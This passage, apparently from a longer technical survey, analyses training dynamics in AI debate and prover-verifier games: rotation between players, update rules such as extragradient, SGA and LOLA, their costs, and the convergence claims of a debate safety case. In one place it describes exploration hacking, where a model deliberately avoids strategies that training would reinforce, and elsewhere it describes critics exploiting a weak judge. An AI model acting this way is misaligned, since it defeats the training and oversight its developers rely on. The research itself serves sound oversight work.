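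The schedule alone may explain the flat KL divergence. The main run had at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run completed 120 iterations in four days, which gave the prover 24 updates. Guan and Hou call the failure structural and say it doesn't come merely from insufficient scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among its likely causes. In addition, the estimator learned to match the judge's labels, whereas in the original protocol its reward is the negative of the prover's, so the experiment didn't test the zero-sum game that the theory describes.

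### Signs that would distinguish rotation from other failures

No run in this section demonstrates rotation. The fluctuating verifier in the image task is the closest candidate, but confirming rotation would require a regular cycle between the two players in the training record.

The competition-mathematics runs point to a different problem, which is that the protocol always gives the critic the last word and never rewards it for honesty. Harsh criticism in the final turn seems to work against almost any solution, so the critic's best strategy hardly depends on what the proposer does. Without that dependence, training doesn't rotate as it does in the preference games. A better optimiser would probably have brought the critic to the same strategy sooner.

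However, the runs were short. A steady drift over 100 steps could also be the first quarter of a 400-step cycle. The trainer could check by playing saved checkpoints against each other. Suppose the players in the hidden-flaw game circle at a distance of 0.3, and we save the prover when $x=0.3$ and $y=0$. A verifier saved a quarter of a cycle later catches this prover 68 per cent of the time, but one saved three quarters of a cycle later catches it only 32 per cent of the time. If the critic has instead found a way to exploit the judge, later critics should keep beating both earlier and later proposers. If neither player has learned anything, all the checkpoints should perform about equally.

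This test takes less compute than a training run of 100 steps, which generates 51,200 debates. Running 400 debates for each pairing of ten proposers with ten critics takes 40,000 debates and no gradient updates, and gives each win rate a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

Checkpoint matches don't show whether a failure comes from an exploited judge or a badly designed reward. To find out, the trainer could give the saved transcripts to a stronger judge and compare both judges' verdicts with the correct answers. If the stronger judge isn't fooled by the critic, the weak judge is the main problem. If the critic fools both, the turn order and rewards are more likely to be at fault. The same failure developed gradually with the Qwen judge, which suggests that the weak judge and the turn order and rewards all contributed.

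### What safety arguments assume about convergence

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. The others are that debaters are mostly honest at such an equilibrium, that continued training keeps them honest during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors.

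They split the first claim into three parts: an equilibrium exists that models of realistic size can play, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global. To test the second part, they propose checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable.

Players may still be rotating when training shows diminishing returns. When the players in the hidden-flaw game circle at a distance of 0.3, the verifier's success rate swings between 41 and 59 per cent and averages 50. A smoothed reward curve would look flat, even though the two players could gain a combined 30 to 42 percentage points by switching to their best responses.

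For the third part, Buhl and colleagues point out that equilibria of small tabular games can be computed in polynomial time, though they acknowledge that debate between language models isn't tabular. They think the most important obstacle is *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce, but they say this is mostly a hunch. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a local optimum, and they don't discuss cycling separately.

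One of their proposed tests for exploration hacking would also detect cycling. The trainer freezes one debater and continues to train the other. If the frozen debater's reward falls a lot, the pair was not at equilibrium, whatever the reason. Anil and colleagues ran essentially the same test on their verifiers.

Cycling would also weaken the claim about deployment. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training to keep the error rate low as conditions change. If that training moves the debaters around a cycle, the deployed model changes too, and the error rate measured at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

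The theory of prover-estimator debate states the required accuracy explicitly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a policy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate. Let $\rho$ measure how sensitive a conclusion is to its subclaims: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$. They prove that the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$ if neither player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating, where

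$$\alpha<\frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

The theorem also requires that, on all but a fraction $\epsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions, the prover can split the claim into subclaims it is able to answer, and that the conclusion is no more sensitive to them than $\rho$ allows. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in how earlier versions defined this sensitivity.)

Guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy requires $\epsilon=0.02$. With $\rho=4$, an example value from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and a depth of 3, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00008 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. In the small board games described earlier, policy-gradient players remained exploitable by well over 0.1, and even the best solvers with exact payoffs reached only about 0.0004. Meeting the bound is sufficient for accuracy but may not be necessary. However, no known training method for language models has been shown to reach that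 precision.

Sampling noise makes the target harder to reach. In the same example, the reward for the prover's initial answer is at most 1/256, while the final round's reward can be up to 1. If the final reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the trainer needs about 16,000 debates before the standard error of the average reward falls to 1/256.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging the success of training by the prover's average payoff, because a prover that is often wrong can't earn much against a good estimator. This works only if the estimator has learned to respond well, since a dishonest prover can also earn a high payoff against a weak one.

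### Which player should learn faster

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for every prover update, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response. Guan and Hou followed this schedule. Hammond and Adam-Day want the opposite equilibrium, in which the verifier commits first, and they describe a method for reaching it that updates the prover faster.

Anil and colleagues also prove that their game has the right equilibria when the verifier commits first but the wrong ones when the prover does. To see why, suppose that in their bit task the prover sends the honest token half the time for each bit and an ambiguous token otherwise. The verifier's best response is to accept an ambiguous token half the time. If the prover treats the verifier as fixed, proving more of the true cases lowers its loss. But if it accounts for the verifier then trusting ambiguous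 tokens less, the same change raises its loss. Ordinary gradient steps with a faster verifier therefore lead to useful proofs, whereas a prover that anticipates the verifier's response learns to send only ambiguous tokens.

Extragradient doesn't calculate how a change by the prover would alter the verifier's response. Methods that do could help or harm training, depending on which player the protocol needs to commit first.

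## What each update would need in debate or prover training

Suppose two models with separate parameters $w_1$ and $w_2$ write a transcript together, and a fixed judge gives it a reward $R$ that the first model minimises and the second maximises. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the *score vectors*, the gradients of each model's log-probability of its own text. With $g_1=\mathbb E[R\,s_1]$ and $g_2=\mathbb E[R\,s_2]$, the game gradient is

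$$\xi=(g_1,\,-g_2),$$

and one batch of transcripts gives an estimate for both players. Unless a source is named, the transcript-level updates and costs below are derivations from the definitions of the four rules, not published results.

### Optimistic steps from stored gradients

For an optimistic update, the trainer keeps each player's gradient from the previous batch and steps along twice the new gradient minus the old one. This needs no extra transcripts. If the noise in the two gradients is independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the combined step has variance $4\sigma^2+\sigma^2=5\sigma^2$.

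Over a long run, the noise does less harm than that suggests. Each batch's noise enters one step with weight 2 and the next with weight −1, which gives it a net weight of 1, the same as in ordinary training.

Clipping can break this cancellation. Suppose the gradient is 3 on one batch and 0 on the batches before and after it. The two optimistic steps are 6 and −3, which add up to 3. If the trainer clips every step to length 1, they become 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so the batch has no lasting effect. Clipping each batch's gradient before combining them is safer, because the steps are then 2 and −1, which add up to 1.

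Adam causes a different problem. If the trainer gives Adam the combined gradient and noise dominates, Adam's estimate of the squared gradient grows fivefold, so its steps shrink by a factor of about 2.2. Comparing this with ordinary Adam at the same learning rate would then partly compare step sizes. Optimistic Adam combines Adam's steps instead. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, it uses $0.2g_t+0.8m_{t-1}$, which is still strong positive momentum and, by the earlier calculation, doesn't stop the hidden-flaw game from spiralling outwards.

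Many trainers also make several passes over each batch. The opponent's text is the same in every pass, so the change in gradient between passes doesn't show how the opponent has changed. The trainer would have to treat the total parameter change from each batch as one gradient, then double the latest change and subtract the previous one. Doubling can exceed PPO's limit on update size. If an action's probability had risen by the limit of 20 per cent, doubling the change would raise it by about 44 per cent before the subtraction.

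### Extragradient needs fresh transcripts

For extragradient, the trainer generates a batch, takes a trial step with copies of both models, and has the copies debate each other to generate a second batch. It then computes the gradients from that second batch and applies them to the original parameters.

The second batch is essential. If the trainer reuses the first batch and only recalculates each model's score vector at the trial point, the opponent's trial step has no effect on the result, so the update lacks the cross terms that cancel rotation.

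The 2026 debate run on competition mathematics cost about $2.50 a step. A little under half went to reading and generating text, and the rest to computing gradients. Extragradient does both twice per step, so it would cost about $5 a step.

A smaller trial batch would reduce the extra cost. Noise in the trial step is multiplied by the step's length and the game Jacobian before it reaches the final update. In the hidden-flaw game with $h=0.1$, a full-sized trial batch raises the variance of the update by 1 per cent, and a quarter-sized batch raises it by 4 per cent. In the debate run, 128 trial debates before the usual 512 would cost about 3.10 dollars a step. This saving depends on a short trial step, since with a step of length 1 the quarter-sized batch would multiply the variance by five.

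### The cross-derivative in SGA and consensus optimization

SGA needs to know how each player's gradient changes when the opponent's parameters move. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities that the two models give to their own text, times a factor for the judge that has no trainable parameters. Differentiating $\mathbb E[R]$ with respect to $w_1$ brings in a factor of $s_1$. Differentiating again with respect to $w_2$ brings in $s_2$, because $s_1$ doesn't depend on $w_2$ once the text is fixed. The cross-derivative is therefore

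$$\nabla_1\nabla_2\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E[R\,s_1s_2^\top].$$

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, published this estimator with a discounted reward at every time step. The updates need only the product of this matrix with a vector $v$:

$$\mathbb E[R\,s_1s_2^\top]\,v=\mathbb E[R\,s_1\,(s_2\cdot v)].$$

The factor $s_2\cdot v$ is a single number for each transcript, the rate at which the log-probability of the second model's text changes as that model's parameters move along $v$. The trainer can estimate it by scoring the same text with a copy of the model shifted slightly along $v$, so the code needs no second derivatives.

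In a zero-sum game, the rotational component contains only cross-derivatives, so SGA's directions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{player 1:}\quad & g_1+\gamma\,\mathbb E[R\,s_1\,(s_2\cdot g_2)]\\
\text{player 2:}\quad & -g_2+\gamma\,\mathbb E[R\,s_2\,(s_1\cdot g_1)]
\end{aligned}$$

and each player steps against its own line. Player 1's direction equals $\mathbb E[R\,(1+\gamma\,s_2\cdot g_2)\,s_1]$, an ordinary policy gradient that gives more weight to transcripts the opponent is about to make more likely. To first order, this is the gradient player 1 would see if only its opponent took a trial step of length $\gamma$.

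Consensus optimization adds these cross terms and also each player's own second derivatives. For player 1 the additional term is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[R\left(s_1\,(s_1\cdot g_1)+H_1g_1\right)\right],$$

where $H_1$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first model's log-probability. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, show how to compute such products without building the matrix. Their method constructs an objective that software can differentiate repeatedly, takes the dot product of its gradient with a fixed vector, and differentiates the result.

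They also warn that the usual policy-gradient code gives wrong second derivatives when part of the reward depends on the model's parameters, as a KL penalty does. If the code treats the log-ratio between the policy and the reference as a fixed reward, it computes zero curvature at the reference policy, because the log-ratio there is zero for every transcript. The true curvature of the KL divergence at that point is $\mathbb E[s_1s_1^\top]$. Consensus optimization would therefore lack the damping that the penalty should provide.

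### Independent batches and long transcripts

The trainer has to estimate $v$ as well, and it should use different transcripts for this. Otherwise each transcript's noise appears in both factors and the errors no longer average out. Take the hidden-flaw game at $x=0$, $y=0.1$, with a reward of 1 when the verifier catches the flaw. The prover's true SGA correction is zero there. If the trainer uses the same eight rounds for both factors, the estimate averages −0.10, half the size of the prover's ordinary gradient of 0.2 and opposite in sign. (Subtracting one half from the reward happens to remove this bias here, but it won't in most games.)

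*Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (Loizou, Berard and colleagues, 2020) proposes an unbiased gradient estimator for minimizing the squared length of the game gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) applies this estimator to consensus optimization by differentiating the inner product of two independently sampled gradients. Both papers sample from a fixed list of losses. In debate, the distribution of transcripts depends on the policies, so the derivative must also include the score-vector terms above.

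The trainer can split a batch of 512 in half, estimate the opponent's gradient on one half, use it to reweight the other half, then swap the halves and average. This requires another scoring pass and a second round of gradient computation, but no extra debates.

Variance is the bigger obstacle. A score vector is a sum over tokens, and the terms are uncorrelated because each has mean zero given the text before it. The variance of $s_2\cdot v$ therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens the second model writes. The ordinary gradient contains one such sum, and the cross term contains a product of two. If both players write 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the variance of the ordinary gradient grows roughly tenfold and that of the cross term roughly a hundredfold. In games with rewards along the way, the estimator can reduce variance by pairing each reward with only the actions before it.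 This doesn't help in a debate with a single verdict at the end, because every action comes before the reward.

Subtracting a constant baseline from $R$ makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the expected cross-derivative unchanged, since $\mathbb E[s_1s_2^\top]=0$. At the centre of the hidden-flaw game, the estimate from one round is either 4 or 0 without a baseline, and always 2 with a baseline of one half. A baseline won't remove all the noise with language models, but it was also important for accurate estimates in the DiCE experiments.

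### Evidence from opponent shaping

The 2017 paper introduced LOLA, in which each player accounts for its effect on the opponent's next update. LOLA's correction multiplies the effect of the opponent's parameters on the player's own reward by the cross-derivative of the *opponent's* reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, both factors have the opposite sign from SGA's, so their product is the same. LOLA's published update is therefore the same as SGA's, with the opponent's assumed step size as the weight $\gamma$.

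The LOLA experiment on repeated Matching Pennies is therefore also a test of SGA with policy gradients. Over 50 runs, LOLA players reached the equilibrium strategy with probability 93.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent for ordinary policy-gradient players. With exact gradients, the figures were 98.8 and 0 per cent. This is good evidence that the cross-derivative estimator can cancel rotation when rewards are sampled. But each policy consisted of only five probabilities, and every update used 4,000 episodes. At the prices of the 2026 debate run, a step with 4,000 debates would cost about 20 dollars, and the transcripts would be much longer than the Matching Pennies episodes.

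The 2018 paper reduced the batch in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to 64 episodes, a size at which the original LOLA estimator did not learn stably. Its version of LOLA differentiates through a simulated opponent update instead of adding a correction term. In a zero-sum game with one simulated update, this is equivalent to first order to SGA with twice the weight.

Later work relies even less on explicit second derivatives. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) treats the opponent's updates as random and estimates a player's influence on them from samples. It also warns that detailed second-derivative information can hurt when the player's model of its opponent is inaccurate. This matters for debaters because LOLA and SGA assume the opponent takes a plain gradient step, while the real opponent probably uses Adam with clipping.

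*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes a version closer to PPO. The method simulates the opponent's update, generates new episodes against the updated opponent, and penalises both players for moving too far from their previous policies. An extragradient trainer could likewise limit its trial step by how much the model's outputs change instead of how far its parameters move.

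### One network in both roles

So far each player has had its own parameters, but trainers often use one network for both roles. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) analyses this arrangement in safety training, where one model writes attacks and defends against them. The update is the sum of the two roles' gradients, so a step that improves the defender also changes the attacker.

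In the hidden-flaw game with one shared parameter, $x=y=\theta$, the prover's gradient step is $-h\theta$ and the verifier's is $+h\theta$. The steps cancel, so the network never changes. Real models get a prompt that specifies their role, so the steps cancel only partially.

Sharing doesn't always remove rotation, though. With shared parameters $\theta$, the combined gradient is $g_1-g_2$ and the rotational component of its Jacobian is

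$$\mathbb E[R\,(s_1s_2^\top-s_2s_1^\top)].$$

When one network plays both roles, the antisymmetric part of the combined gradient's Jacobian is zero if the network has only one parameter, but not in rock-paper-scissors, where a single network playing itself still circles. Optimistic and extragradient steps apply directly to the combined gradient. SGA needs the antisymmetric matrix, which the trainer can multiply by a vector using the same estimator as before. For every rule, the code must compute each role's gradient only through that role's own text, because the two roles' rewards sum to zero and gradients taken through the whole transcript would cancel.

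La Malfa and colleagues recommend separate LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The four rules then apply unchanged, and storing an old gradient or a trial copy takes little memory. In matches between the two systems, attackers with separate adapters had a success rate about 10 per cent higher than shared-weight attackers. This supports separating the roles, but it isn't evidence of rotation, because the experiment compared architectures, not update rules.

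### A judge or verifier that learns

A frozen judge adds no trainable parameters to the game. If it outputs a probability, the trainer can reduce noise by using that probability as the reward instead of sampling a verdict.

If a verifier learns but only gives a final verdict, it can't affect the text that came before, so the trainer can update the verifier first, use it to re-score the existing transcripts, and then update the prover. This gives alternating descent-ascent without generating new transcripts. In the hidden-flaw game, these alternating updates keep the players on a closed loop.

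A longer look-ahead makes them converge. Let the prover use the verdicts of a trial verifier that has taken a step of length $\tau$, while the real verifier takes its ordinary step of length $h$:

$$x'=x-h(y+\tau x),\qquad y'=y+hx.$$

The determinant of this update is $1-h\tau+h^2$, so the players spiral inwards for small $h$ whenever $\tau>h$. With $\tau=1$ and $h=0.1$, the squared distance falls by 9 per cent per step on average. The update requires extra verifier updates and re-scoring, but no new arguments from the prover.

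This shortcut fails if the verifier asks questions during the exchange, as in the protocols of Hammond and Adam-Day, because a new verifier would produce different conversations. A judge that learns during debate training is a third player, so SGA would need a cross term for every pair of players. The debaters' rewards would still sum to zero, but that would not make the three-player game zero-sum.

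### Rewards that do not sum to zero

Optimistic and extragradient updates need no change when the players have separate rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ and each maximises its own. For SGA, player 1 should add

$$\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E\left[(R_1-R_2)\,s_1\,(s_2\cdot u_2)\right],\qquad u_2=\mathbb E[R_2\,s_2],$$

to the ordinary gradient of its expected reward. This is the sampled version of a result by Letcher and colleagues for games with two payoff matrices, where the rotational component depends only on the difference between the matrices.

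Suppose the prover earns 1 when the verifier accepts, and the verifier earns 1 when its verdict is correct. On a sound argument the two rewards are equal, so the transcript contributes nothing to the correction. The correction comes entirely from unsound arguments, where the players conflict. Some policy-gradient methods divide each role's reward by its own standard deviation, and the rewards would then no longer cancel on sound arguments.

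LOLA can push the players away from a fixed point of the original game, because its correction contains the gradient of the player's reward with respect to the opponent's parameters, which may not be zero there. SGA's correction instead contains the gradient of the opponent's reward with respect to the opponent's own parameters, which is zero at a fixed point. Letcher and colleagues also report this problem with LOLA, and Hammond and Adam-Day note that interpolating between LOLA and a plain look-ahead step restores local convergence to stable fixed points.

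Consensus optimization needs the second derivatives of both players' rewards in this setting.

### Counting the cost in transcripts

Alternating updates required the least computation when measured in gradients per player. With sampled debates they lose part of that advantage, because the second player needs transcripts generated after the first player's update. If both players learn from a batch sampled before either update, the update is simultaneous, even if the code updates one player first. Full alternation in the 2026 debate run would cost between $3.50 and $4 a step. In the version with one proposal and one critique, the trainer could update the critic first, then keep the proposals and regenerate only the critiques before updating the proposer.

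The table gives the number of batches needed to halve the distance to equilibrium in the slower of the two earlier hidden-flaw games, one with ordinary stakes and one with negligible stakes. The pull is the strength of the damping towards the centre, for instance from KL regularisation. The first two columns use the earlier step sizes, about half the stable limit. In the last column, sampling noise limits every method to a step size of 0.01.

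| Rule | Pull 0.01 | Pull 0.1 | Pull 0.01, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 13,900 | 139 | 13,900 |
| Extragradient | 278 | 28 | 13,900 |
| Optimistic | 239 | 24 | 6,900 |
| Alternating steps | 138 | 13 | 13,900 |

Plain simultaneous steps with a tenfold stronger pull toward the reference policy beat both extragradient and the optimistic rule with the weaker pull. The stronger pull adds no computation per step, but if the reference policy is wrong, it moves the equilibrium further from the correct one.

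Extragradient has no advantage in the last column, because it needs half as many steps as the plain rule but two batches for each. The large advantages in the other columns come from longer steps, which noisy gradients may not allow. With a step of 0.001, rotation would barely slow the plain rule, and extragradient would need almost twice as many batches for the same progress.

SGA and consensus optimization with a fixed weight still contract strongly at small steps, but only in the game with ordinary stakes. In the other game, the pull alone determines progress, so at a step of 0.01 both methods would still need about 6,900 batches, even with noise-free estimates of their corrections.

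A trainer can test whether noise is limiting the learning rate before adding a second batch to each update. If a batch four times as large makes a higher learning rate stable, noise was the limit, and the extra compute is better used for more debates per step. If the larger batch makes no difference, rotation is one possible cause, and a short extragradient run at the higher learning rate would test for it.
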